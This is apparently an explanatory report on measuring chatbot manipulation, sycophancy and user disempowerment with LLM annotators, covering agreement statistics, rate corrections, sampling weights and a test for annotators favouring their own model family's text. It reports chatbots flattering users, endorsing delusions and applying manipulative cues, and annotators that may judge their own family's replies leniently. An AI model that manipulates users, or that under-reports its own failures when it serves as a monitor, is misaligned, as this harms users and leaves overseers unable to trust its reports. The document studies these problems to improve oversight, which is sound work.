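Suppose a developer asks a chatbot about each of its 1,000 conversations, 100 of which contain manipulation, and the chatbot wrongly reports manipulation in 45 of the other 900. The value of its remaining answers depends on its miss rate, the share of the 100 manipulative conversations in which it denies manipulation.

| Miss rate | Admissions that are true | Denials that are false |
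|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 of 125 (64%) | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| 70% | 30 of 75 (40%) | 70 of 925 (7.6%) |

Before asking, the developer would have put the chance of manipulation in any conversation at 10 percent. With the higher miss rate, a denial lowers it only to 7.6 percent. An admission raises it to 40 percent, which is a good reason to read the conversation but not enough to count it as manipulation. An admission that quotes a sentence or names a specific omission is more useful than an apology, because someone can check it against the conversation.

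To measure how often a model misses manipulation, the developer needs conversations in which people have already identified it, including subtle cases. The developer must ask the model about them in the same words and at the same point in the session as in normal use. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes the disclosure of failures as unstable under reinforcement learning, so the developer should measure the miss rate again after further training.

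## How well model codes agree with human codes

A researcher needs human codes to measure how often a model misses manipulation. These can come from crowd workers, experts, the study's authors or the users themselves, and these groups often disagree. For example, a gym's chatbot might tell a hesitant customer, "Most people your age already train twice a week." A crowd worker might read this as a plain fact, a psychologist as social conformity pressure, and the customer as friendly encouragement. A model that finds no sign of manipulation would agree with the crowd worker and contradict the psychologist.

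### Experts and lay raters on DeepMind's cues

Akbulut and colleagues used two sets of replies to test the judge that counted manipulative cues in DeepMind's experiment. The first set contained clear positive and negative examples of each cue, labelled by two to five professors who study manipulation, deception, persuasion or influence. The judge had an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938 against their labels.

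The second set was a "challenge set" of up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two lay raters labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. The judge's accuracy against their labels fell to 0.573 and its precision to 0.699.

The replies changed along with the raters, so this drop does not prove that experts and lay raters see manipulation differently. A third comparison, in which experts labelled a few replies from the challenge set, is more informative. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay raters, which is slightly worse than chance.

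The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has captured "a more stable, albeit conservative, representation" of the cues. The figures do suggest that the judge is conservative. If the published figures pool all the cues, its yes codes matched the lay raters' codes 69.9 percent of the time, but its codes overall matched only 57.3 percent of the time. Its no codes must then have matched less than 57.3 percent of the time, so the lay raters saw a cue in more than two in five of the cases that the judge coded no.

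The word "stable" has less support. An alpha of 0.15 is far below 0.667, the minimum Klaus Krippendorff suggested for tentative conclusions. The validation also did not test whether the judge gives the same codes on a second run or with a reworded prompt. Outside experts had helped DeepMind define the cues, which may have slightly raised agreement between the experts and the judge. Without figures for how well the experts agreed with one another, nobody can tell how closely the judge could have agreed with them.

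The judge therefore seems able to separate blatant cues from harmless replies, but its coding of borderline replies is little more reliable than a single rater's opinion. The paper does not name the judge model, so readers can't tell whether it is related to Gemini 3 Pro, whose replies it coded.

### When the authors are the reference

Moore and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's labels with their own. For each of their 28 codes, they took ten messages the model had flagged and ten random ones, 560 in total. Three authors labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. Their agreement with one another was 0.613 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The model's agreement with their majority label was 0.566.

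This comparison favors the model because a majority of three people makes fewer errors than one person does, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose a code applies to half the messages and each person independently gets 85 percent of them right. Two people then agree on 74.5 percent of messages, for a kappa of 0.49. The majority of three is right 93.9 percent of the time, and an equally accurate fourth person agrees with it on 80.7 percent of messages, for a kappa of 0.61. A model as good as a typical coder should therefore score clearly higher against the majority than the people score against one another, but Gemini scored slightly lower.

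The sample also contained far more positives than ordinary chat logs, because half of it was messages the model had flagged. In the random half, the majority found the coded feature in 25 of 280 messages, while the model flagged 49. Only 19 of those flags matched the majority's codes, a precision of 0.388, and kappa fell to 0.448. The researchers had also revised the codebook in several rounds after studying their disagreements with the model, so outsiders would probably agree with the model less often.

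Agreement varied greatly from code to code. Each row below is based on only 20 messages, so the figures are rough.

| What the chatbot does | Kappa, model with human majority | Kappa among the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Misrepresents itself as sentient | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Endorses a delusion | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 0.24 | 0.17 |
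| Expresses platonic affinity | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The model was good at finding declarations of love and claims to be conscious, which usually contain recognisable words. It flagged 13 of the 20 messages for grand significance, but the human majority upheld only 4. One of the study's main results, that chatbots ascribed grand significance in 37.5 percent of their messages, depends on this code. The humans hardly agreed with each other on it either, so the disagreement may be due as much to the definition as to the model.

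Two authors also read every message that the model flagged for a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, and used only the confirmed messages in their analysis. This removes false positives but doesn't recover messages that the model missed, for instance because the user referred to suicide with a euphemism.

The human majority was not always right. In one message, the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the Earth. Two of three raters saw no misrepresentation of its abilities, but on review the researchers thought the message probably should have counted as one. In another case, all three raters rejected a code the model had assigned, but the researchers suspected the model was right.

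### Good averages and bad codes

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable users. Gemini 3 Flash sorted each chatbot message into one of seven categories, such as advice, emotional validation, belief agreement, and pushback or referral, and each user message into one of five. Two authors independently labelled 300 exchanges. Gemini's kappa was 0.70 with one author and 0.59 with the other, while the two authors' kappa with each other was 0.66. Gemini therefore agreed with the authors about as well as they agreed with each other. However, a respectable overall kappa can hide seriously weak agreement on the one code a researcher cares about.

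For belief agreement, however, Gemini found only 31 percent of the cases that the first author had marked and 46 percent of those that the second had. It usually labeled the missed cases as emotional validation. If a user writes, "Everyone at work is plotting against me," the reply "That sounds exhausting" is emotional validation, and "You're right, they are" is belief agreement. Researchers studying sycophancy need this distinction most. Gemini also found only 29 to 34 percent of pushback and referrals, and again mostly labeled the rest as validation. These errors made the chatbots look both less sycophantic and less willing to challenge users than they were.

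The first and second authors had developed the categories together over ten rounds of coding, but they differed in how often they agreed with Gemini. When Gemini coded belief agreement as present, the first author agreed 91 percent of the time and the second 55 percent.

Chu and colleagues also tested whether the annotator needed more context. Raising the usual limit of four earlier turns to 16 changed about 10 percent of the codes for chatbot messages in a subsample, while replacing Gemini with Claude Opus 4.8 changed 24 percent. The choice of annotator therefore affected the codes more than the length of the context did. The test doesn't show which codes were more accurate, because the human labels covered only the version with the shorter context.

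A model and a person can also code differently even when their kappas are similar. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models questions, challenged their answers with lines such as "That's completely false", and had Llama 3.3 70B code the 32,340 replies. One code recorded whether the model maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its original claim. An expert labelled 320 replies, and a second expert labelled 100 of those. On this code, kappa was 0.52 between Llama and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The researchers suggest that much of the difficulty comes from distinguishing the four responses rather than from Llama.

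On the 100 replies that both experts coded, the judge was worse than a second person. The experts gave the same code to 69 replies, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those (44.9 percent). Even if it also matched the first expert on all 31 replies where the experts differed, it would agree with that expert on only 62 of the 100, while the second expert did so on 69. The judge's 0.52 comes from the full set of 320 replies, which must have been easier for it on average.

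The judge did much better when the researchers merged the four categories into two, keeping the claim and dropping it. It then matched the experts on 85.2 percent of the replies where the experts had originally agreed with each other. On explicit apologies, the judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.94, compared with 0.91 between the experts. A chatbot can apologise without dropping its claim, as in "My apologies for the error. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", and an annotator can detect the apology without judging how much the chatbot has changed its claim.

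Models and people can also use a scoring scale differently. Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o score dialogues for 15 manipulation strategies, each from 0 to 10, and compared the totals with human scores for 1,680 dialogues. Most of GPT-4o's totals fell between 20 and 40, but some people's ranged from 0 to 120. The researchers therefore standardised each person's scores, and GPT-4o's, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the human and GPT-4o scores was then 0.459.

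Squaring the correlation of 0.459 gives 0.21, so the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The researchers cite the p-value, $2.77 \times 10^{-88}$, as strong evidence of consistency, but with 1,680 dialogues it shows only that the correlation is not zero. Two people scored each dialogue, but the researchers do not report the correlation between the two sets of human scores, which would show whether 0.459 is poor or about as good as people can manage.

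Like AUROC, the correlation does not show whether the judge scores more harshly overall than the human coders. The judge may well have been too harsh, because the prompt told it not to give zeros lightly and to identify as many strategies as it could. The correlation therefore offers some support for ranking dialogues by their scores, but none for the claim that a dialogue with a total of 30 is manipulative.

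### How far people agree about manipulation

Some of this disagreement would remain if no AI were involved. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*, in which contestants scheme to vote one another out. Five students, who had attended training sessions and received a manual of definitions, judged whether each dialogue contained mental manipulation and which of 11 techniques it used. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.429, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

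The students found shaming and anger fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. The last three depend on facts outside the dialogue, since a contestant who denies a plot may be telling the truth. GPT-4o also did poorly, identifying the techniques with an accuracy of only 0.42 even with the study's best prompt.

A low kappa among human coders makes the majority label less trustworthy. If three of five trained students label a case as manipulation and two don't, a model that labels it as not manipulation is counted as wrong even though two of the students agree with it. One remedy is to keep the individual votes and report the model's errors separately for unanimous and divided cases. Better definitions alone may not fix a model that gets unanimous cases wrong.

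Human disagreement is much less of an obstacle when coding tasks depend on plain wording or clear topics, as with the apology code and the invented social media posts that Haman's best models sorted almost perfectly. These results show that a model can follow a codebook, but not that it can tell warranted praise from flattery, on which trained people may disagree.

### Deciding whether a model may replace a person

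A kappa close to the human one can be a misleading reason to use a model, as the majority vote example shows, but researchers often give it as their justification. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a fairer comparison, which tests whether the model represents a group of coders about as well as one of its members does.

The test needs at least three people who have coded the same items. The researcher sets one person aside and, for each item, checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining coders. Ties count for both. She repeats this for every person.

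Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla code 200 chatbot replies for false urgency. With Ana set aside, the model agrees with Ben and Carla better than she does on 20 replies, worse on 32, and equally well on 148. The model is at least as good as Ana on 168 replies, a share of 0.84, and Ana is at least as good as the model on 180, a share of 0.90. The model passes this comparison if

$$\text{model's share} > \text{person's share} - \varepsilon$$

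by more than chance would explain. The margin $\varepsilon$ reflects how much human coding costs. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because a researcher may accept a larger shortfall when the alternative is expensive. Here the shortfall is 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.036, so it is about 2.5 standard errors below a margin of 0.15. If the model passes for at least half of the coders, after a correction for making several comparisons, the researcher may use it in place of a person.

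Moore and colleagues had three labels for every message and Khanna and colleagues had five for every dialogue, which is enough to run the test. The companion, epistemic authority and CogManip studies had at most two labels per item.

Passing the test would still not show that a model codes influence reliably. If a cue appears in 5 percent of replies and every rater recognises it, a model that always answers no does worse than each rater on those replies and ties on the rest. Its shortfall of 0.05 is well within the margin, so a model that never finds a cue could pass the basic form of the test. Researchers should run the test on a sample with many positives, or report recall beside it. The test is also easy to pass when raters barely agree with one another, because the model only has to agree with them about as well as they agree among themselves. On borderline cues like those in DeepMind's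 challenge set, a pass would mean only that the model is no more erratic than the raters.

### What users can add

Users know whether they were playing along, whether they felt pressured and what they came to believe, but outside coders can't see these things. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* combined automated coding of more than 3 million conversations with a survey of more than 4,000 users. In a separate trial, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days and answered questions about outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Because OpenAI was coding conversations with its own chatbot, users' answers are a valuable check that does not come from a model.

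A survey can show whether people whose chats contain many signs of attachment also say that they feel dependent. If they don't report dependence, the codes may be wrong, or the signs may have been harmless. The survey cannot show which of a thousand messages the annotator miscoded, because users answer about the past month as a whole.

Users can also miss cues. In DeepMind's public policy conversations, replies contained cues more than three times as often when the model had instructions to manipulate. Yet Akbulut and colleagues report that participants in the two groups rated the chatbot almost equally helpful on average, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5, and only slightly less balanced with the instructions (3.50) than without them (3.70). If these participants' judgments had been the reference for the cue codes, many correct flags might have been counted as false positives.

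Users' answers also depend on when they are asked. In the study of delusional spirals, the users or their relatives had come to see the chatbot use as harmful by the time they shared the logs. During a spiral, some of these users might have described the chatbot as their closest friend. Users are therefore the best reference for whether a passage was meant sincerely or as play, and an essential one for outcomes, but a weak one for whether a reply contained a manipulative technique.

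### What agreement reveals about self-serving error

Most of these studies had a model code text by other companies' models or by people, so they offer little evidence about self-annotation.

| Study | Annotator | Source of the text | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Not named | Gemini 3 Pro in the main experiment | Unknown |
| Moore and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Mostly GPT-4o | Different developers |
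| Chu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1, Character.AI, Replika | Different developers |
| Alnasser and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 models, including the annotator and a smaller Llama | Partly the same model |
| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4o | 13 models, including three others from OpenAI | Partly the same developer |
| Khanna and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B | Reality-show contestants | No author model |

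When a model annotates replies from an unrelated model, its agreement with human coders shows how hard a code is and which mistakes the annotator tends to make. Gemini confused belief agreement with validation when annotating other companies' chatbots, so the same confusion in its own conversations would not by itself be evidence of self-serving bias. But these studies can't show whether Gemini would miss more cases in its own replies.

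Even the two studies with some related text do not answer this question, because they pool the results. Suppose an annotator codes equal numbers of flattering replies from 14 models, including itself, and misses 20 percent of those from the other models but 40 percent of its own. The published overall recall would be 78.6 percent, only slightly below the 80 percent it would reach if it missed 20 percent of its own replies too.

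Yue and colleagues' data could provide a better test. People scored 280 dialogues from each of six models, including GPT-5.4. The GPT-4o judge gave GPT-5.4 much lower manipulation scores than other models of similar general ability, and the researchers suggest that its training may have made it less manipulative. GPT-4o could also have favoured a model from its own family. If its scores, relative to the human scores, are lower for GPT-5.4 than for the other five models, that would support family preference. This comparison still works with standardised scores, because each person scored dialogues from all six models.

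Alnasser and colleagues' sample is too small for such a test. It has 320 labelled replies, about 23 per model, and only some of those would contain any given feature. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20 to 40 percent, a researcher needs about 80 human-confirmed cases from the annotator's own text and another 80 from other models. If a form of manipulation appears in one message in a hundred, people would have to read about 8,000 random messages from each group to find 80 cases. Reading only the messages the annotator flagged would be far quicker, but it would leave out the misses the comparison needs to count.

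## Estimating rates of influence from imperfect codes

Researchers often want to know how common a form of influence is. They usually have a model code many conversations and report the share it flags. When the influence is rare, this share can be several times too high, even if the model agrees closely with human coders.

### Why a good annotator can give a bad rate

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and encourages a delusion in 1,000 of them, a base rate of 0.1 percent. The annotator flags 85 percent of those 1,000 (its recall) and 0.2 percent of the harmless conversations (its false-positive rate).

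| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged a delusion | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,848 | 997,152 | 1,000,000 |

Only 30 percent of the flags are correct. The annotator flagged 0.28 percent of all conversations (the apparent rate), nearly three times the true rate.

A validation study could easily miss this problem, because researchers often test annotators on sets in which about half the examples contain the event. On 1,000 real cases and 1,000 harmless conversations, this annotator would find 850 of the real cases and wrongly flag two harmless ones. Its precision would be 99.8 percent and its kappa 0.85. In the full million, its precision is 30 percent and its kappa 0.44, although it distinguishes the two kinds of conversation equally well.

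The same annotator would undercount a common event. If the chatbot flattered users in 10 percent of its conversations and the annotator had the same error rates for flattery, it would report a rate of 8.7 percent, because it would miss more cases than it wrongly added. Flattery would then appear only about 30 times as common as encouraged delusions, when it was really 100 times as common.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of bias in LLM annotators, recommends that researchers report how common the important label is in a human-coded sample and how far the model's labels shift that figure, along with agreement.

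### Correcting the rate

If a researcher knows the annotator's error rates, she can work backwards to the true rate. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $p$ the apparent rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. The flags consist of real cases that the annotator found and harmless conversations that it wrongly flagged:

$$p = r\theta + f(1 - \theta) = f + (r - f)\theta$$

Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $r - f$ gives

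$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. In the example, it recovers the true rate of 0.1 percent:

$$\theta = \frac{0.002848 - 0.002}{0.85 - 0.002} = 0.001$$

For rare events, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the researcher had estimated it at 0.25 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the corrected rate would fall to 0.04 percent. At 0.3 percent, the formula would give a negative number. An error in recall matters less here, since a recall of 75 percent instead of 85 percent would raise the corrected rate only to 0.11 percent.

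Measuring a false-positive rate this precisely requires people to code many conversations. Suppose they code 2,000 harmless conversations, and the annotator flagged four of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.2 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.27 percent. People would have to code about 200,000 harmless conversations to estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points.

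The researcher should make this measurement with human codes that she didn't use to improve the prompt. If she tries several prompts and keeps the one with the fewest false positives, its low count is probably partly due to luck on those particular conversations. Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the human codes into three parts, for developing prompts, choosing between them and measuring the final performance. Even slightly underestimating the false-positive rate matters when events are rare. If the true false-positive rate were 0.25 percent but the researcher measured 0.2 percent, her corrected rate would be 0.16 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

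The correction can also fail because the annotator misses too many cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that monitor AI agents carrying out transactions, and illustrates the correction with a recall of about 20 percent. With that recall and no false positives, an apparent rate of 1 percent would mean a true rate of 5 percent. But the study treats such multiples as rough illustrations, because it measured recall for patterns of failure, while the formula needs recall for single turns. Likewise, recall measured for whole conversations cannot correct a rate of influence per reply.

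*Catching One in Five* also argues that when a judge flags nothing, the true rate could be anything unless people have checked some of the conversations. There may have been no problems, or the judge may be unable to detect them.

### Choosing which conversations people check

A simple random sample of 2,500 from the million conversations would probably contain only two or three real cases, while a sample of only flagged conversations would contain none of the real cases that were not flagged. It is better to sample from both flagged and unflagged conversations and record each one's chance of selection.

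Suppose people read 500 of the 2,848 flagged conversations and 2,000 of the 997,152 unflagged ones. Each flagged conversation they read then stands for 5.7 flagged conversations, and each unflagged one for 499. These numbers are the sampling weights. If 149 of the 500 are real cases, the estimate for all 2,848 flagged conversations is 149 × 5.7, or about 850, give or take about 110.

The misses are much harder to estimate. There are 150 of them among nearly a million conversations, so the sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations will probably contain none. But finding none is consistent with as many as 1,500 misses in the full set, and finding one would add 499 cases to the estimate.

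People can narrow this range by reading more of the conversations where misses are likely, such as those that scored just below the cut-off or that a second model flagged. Suppose a second model flags 5,000 of the conversations that the first model didn't, and these include 100 of the 150 misses. If people sample 1,000 of the 5,000, they should find about 20 misses, each with a weight of 5. They still have to sample the conversations that neither model flagged, which contain the other 50 misses.

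Leaving out the sampling weights can badly distort an agreement figure. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-4o mini code whether the chatbot completed the user's task in conversations from WildChat. The two researchers then coded 300 conversations, 100 from each of the model's three categories, without seeing its labels. One agreed with the model on 39 percent of them and the other on 52 percent. Reweighting the sample to match the mix of labels in the whole collection raised the first researcher's estimated agreement to 81 percent and the second's to 72 percent.

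The table shows why the first figure rose so much. The last column is back-calculated from the two reweighted figures. The totals are below 100 because the researchers could skip non-English conversations.

| Model's label | This researcher agreed | Approximate share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 79 of 83 (95%) | 82% |
| Partially completed | 15 of 92 (16%) | 5% |
| Not completed | 13 of 98 (13%) | 13% |

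The reweighted 81 percent is the better estimate for a typical conversation, which the model labelled as completed. For failures, the relevant figure is in the bottom row, where the researcher confirmed only 13 of the model's 98 labels.

The same weights can help estimate how many conversations really failed. The model labelled about 13 percent as not completed. One researcher's codes imply about 3 percent, and the other's about 15. The researchers disagreed mainly about conversations with no concrete task, such as those where the user wrote only "Hi". The codebook needs to specify whether such conversations count as completed, because reweighting can't settle that.

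A corrected rate also applies only to the population sampled. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that, by the end of the period they studied, 55.3 percent of WildChat conversations asked for text generation, versus 11.6 percent on Copilot. An annotator that rarely raises false alarms about essay requests may raise many more about personal conversations, so its error rates on public data may be wrong for a company's own chatbot.

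### Combining human and model codes

Design-based supervised learning uses the model's codes for every conversation and corrects them with human codes for a sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed it for social scientists who analyse texts that a model has labelled. For a simple rate, the idea comes down to this formula:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{c_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - m_i)\right]$$

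For conversation $i$, $m_i$ is the model's code and $h_i$ is the human code, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. $c_i$ is 1 if a person checked the conversation and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the researcher would select it for checking. If nobody checked a conversation, the formula uses the model's code. If somebody did, the formula adds $h_i - m_i$, multiplied by the sampling weight $1/\pi_i$, to the model's code. In the example above, each false positive in the flagged sample subtracts 5.7 cases, and each miss in the unflagged sample adds 499.

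The estimate is right on average however biased the annotator is, even if it codes its own text leniently. This requires that the human codes are accurate and that every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human coding. Reading only flagged conversations breaks the second condition, because the unflagged ones have no chance of selection. In the full method, a statistical model predicts each human code from the LLM's code and other information about the text, and this prediction replaces $m_i$.

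*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that uses a human-coded sample to correct an estimate based on a model's codes. Suppose a model flags 9 percent of all conversations for influence. In a random sample that people also code, the model flags 10 percent and people flag 7 percent. Subtracting the 3-point difference from the overall rate gives an estimate of 6 percent. If the model's codes are poor, the confidence interval can be wider than one based on the human codes alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to set the weight given to the model's codes.

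Egami and colleagues tested their method on social science datasets of about 500 texts each, using 100 human labels and annotations from Flan-UL2, an older model. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) of each estimated rate in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model's codes alone | 100 human labels alone | Both, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
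| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction removed the large errors in the model's rates for misinformation and toxicity, but it was only slightly better than ignoring the model and using only the 100 human labels. On emotion, the model's uncorrected rate had the smallest typical error, but its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 67 percent of the time, so a researcher would have been too confident in it. None of these methods makes a small human sample sufficient for rare events. If an event occurs in one conversation in a thousand, 100 randomly chosen conversations will usually include no cases for humans to label.

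### When the model and prompt decide the conclusion

Researchers often estimate rates to answer another question, such as whether a new version of a chatbot flatters users less than the old one. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model's coding errors change the answers to such questions. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared the results with those from human codes.

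In 68.3 percent of the cases where the human codes showed a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. A researcher who tried enough combinations could therefore often find one that reversed the conclusion and report only that one.

Reversals were much less common when a researcher did not deliberately seek them. Depending on the model, an average prompt reversed 4 to 16 percent of the real differences. Missing a real difference was the most common error. When missed, invented and reversed differences are all counted, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time and the smallest models about 50 percent.

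These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but accuracy alone did not prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, an F1 score of 96 percent still came with a 16 percent risk of a wrong conclusion. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee a correct conclusion either.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that equally accurate models can give different answers because each has its own pattern of errors. These errors bias a comparison when they correlate with the groups being compared. For example, if a developer trains its chatbot to flatter less openly, an annotator that recognises only open flattery will flag flattery less often, even if the chatbot flatters people as often as before.

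In Baumann's tests, the statistical corrections produced fewer false differences, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than simply pooling human and model codes did. A developer using these corrections to show that its new version is no more manipulative than the old one would therefore be more likely to miss a real increase and report "no significant change". Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting the results from all of them.

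### Why two chatbots need separate error rates

A developer that compares its chatbot with a rival's may try to reduce human coding by measuring the annotator's error rates once and applying them to both. This can preserve the annotator's bias toward the developer's own chatbot. Suppose each chatbot encourages delusions in 1,000 conversations, and the developer's annotator flags 650 of the developer's and 800 of the rival's, with no false positives. If the developer corrects both counts using the 80 percent recall measured on the rival's conversations, it gets about 813 and 1,000. Its own chatbot then appears to encourage delusions in 19 percent fewer conversations, although the true counts are equal.

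Sharing error rates can even make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions had known answers, so the true difference was available for comparison. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
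|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human codes | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures this by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it can magnify small errors more than tenfold. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler advises researchers to weaken their claims when a judge is this unreliable, instead of picking the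 correction with the most favourable result.

### A direct test for self-serving error

Researchers can also use separate error rates to test whether annotators favour their own text. Suppose models A and B each talk to users, and people identify cases of manipulation in both sets of conversations. Both models then annotate all the cases.

| Annotator | Share of A's cases caught | Share of B's cases caught |
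|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 70% |

A catches 15 percentage points fewer of its own cases than of B's. This alone does not show favouritism, because A's manipulation might be subtler, but B catches 10 points more of A's cases than of its own, which helps to rule that out. The difference between the two gaps is −15 − 10 = −25 points. It would be zero, apart from chance, if neither model treated its own text differently.

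To see why, suppose each catch rate is the sum of the annotator's strictness $s$ and the ease of the author's cases $e$, minus a penalty $k$ when the annotator wrote the text:

$$[(s_A + e_A - k_A) - (s_A + e_B)] - [(s_B + e_A) - (s_B + e_B - k_B)] = -(k_A + k_B)$$

Each annotator's strictness cancels because it applies to both sets of cases, and the difficulty of the cases cancels because both annotators read the same ones. This leaves the sum of the two penalties, 25 points, so the average penalty for a model's own text is 12.5 points.

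One model could still account for the whole penalty. A third model, C, which wrote neither set of cases, can be used to separate A's penalty from B's. If C catches 78 percent of A's cases and 80 percent of B's, A's cases are 2 points harder to catch. Subtracting those 2 points from A's 15-point gap gives A a penalty of 13 points, which leaves 12 for B.

If there are 100 confirmed cases from each author and the four catch rates are independent, the 95 percent interval for the average penalty is about 4 to 21 points. That many cases is enough to detect a bias of this size but not to measure it precisely. The calculation also assumes that strictness adds the same number of points for both authors, which is unrealistic when catch rates are near 0 or 100 percent.

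Fiedler's biology results show how the second annotator can prevent the mistaken conclusion that a judge favors its own model family. Gemma 4 31B also served as a judge, and its recall minus false-positive rate was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. It was especially prone to accept Gemma 3's wrong answers. Mistral Large, from another developer, had nearly the same gap (0.29, compared with 0.35 for Gemma 4), and the 95 percent interval around each gap was more than 0.3 wide. On mathematics questions, Gemma 4's gap was smaller than Mistral Large's, so Gemma 3's biology answers were probably just hard to mark.

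A penalty in this test can arise without favouritism if, for example, model A is bad at recognising appeals to guilt and also writes most of them. Comparing the models on one cue at a time can help to distinguish poor recognition from favouritism. The researcher should also run the test on harmless conversations, since a model could favour its own text by raising fewer false alarms about it.

The difference of differences does not reveal a blind spot that both annotators share. Suppose neither model recognises flattery of bad business plans, and this lowers all four catch rates by 30 points, to 35 and 50 percent for A and 50 and 40 percent for B. The difference of differences is still −25, although both models now miss at least half of the cases. People can find the shared misses only by reading conversations that neither model flagged, and only if they recognise the flattery themselves.

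## A large example: Claude coding 1.5 million Claude conversations

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto published rates for several rare kinds of influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Claude models labeled the conversations, and the main check was one person's labels for 50 of them. Because these kinds of influence are rare, ordinary labeling errors could change the results a great deal. So could leniency, since the annotator comes from the same model family as the chatbot.

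### Three distortions and four amplifying factors

The study measures what the researchers call situational disempowerment. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, a chatbot leads her to believe the forest is degraded scrubland when it shelters endangered species. In value judgment distortion, she knows the facts but is pressured to adopt priorities that are not her own. In action distortion, she knows the facts and keeps her own values but submits a public comment, drafted by the chatbot, that does not express her position.

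The main codes measure only the potential for each distortion. Separate codes for actualised distortion require explicit evidence from the user. For beliefs, this can be a statement that the chatbot has convinced him of something false. For values and actions, he generally has to express regret or say that he acted against his own judgment. If the evidence is unclear, the annotator must answer "unknown".

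The researchers also coded four amplifying factors, which they expected to accompany distortion but did not count as harm. These are authority projection (placing the AI's judgment above one's own), emotional attachment, reliance on the AI to function, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. Each of the seven codes is rated none, mild, moderate or severe.

Under this codebook, telling a user that her colleague is "clearly a narcissist" is reality distortion because it states a psychological condition as fact, while telling her that he is a bad person is a value judgment. This distinction is hard to apply. For example, one cluster of severe value judgment distortion includes conversations in which Claude called users' partners "narcissistic".

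### From conversations to percentages

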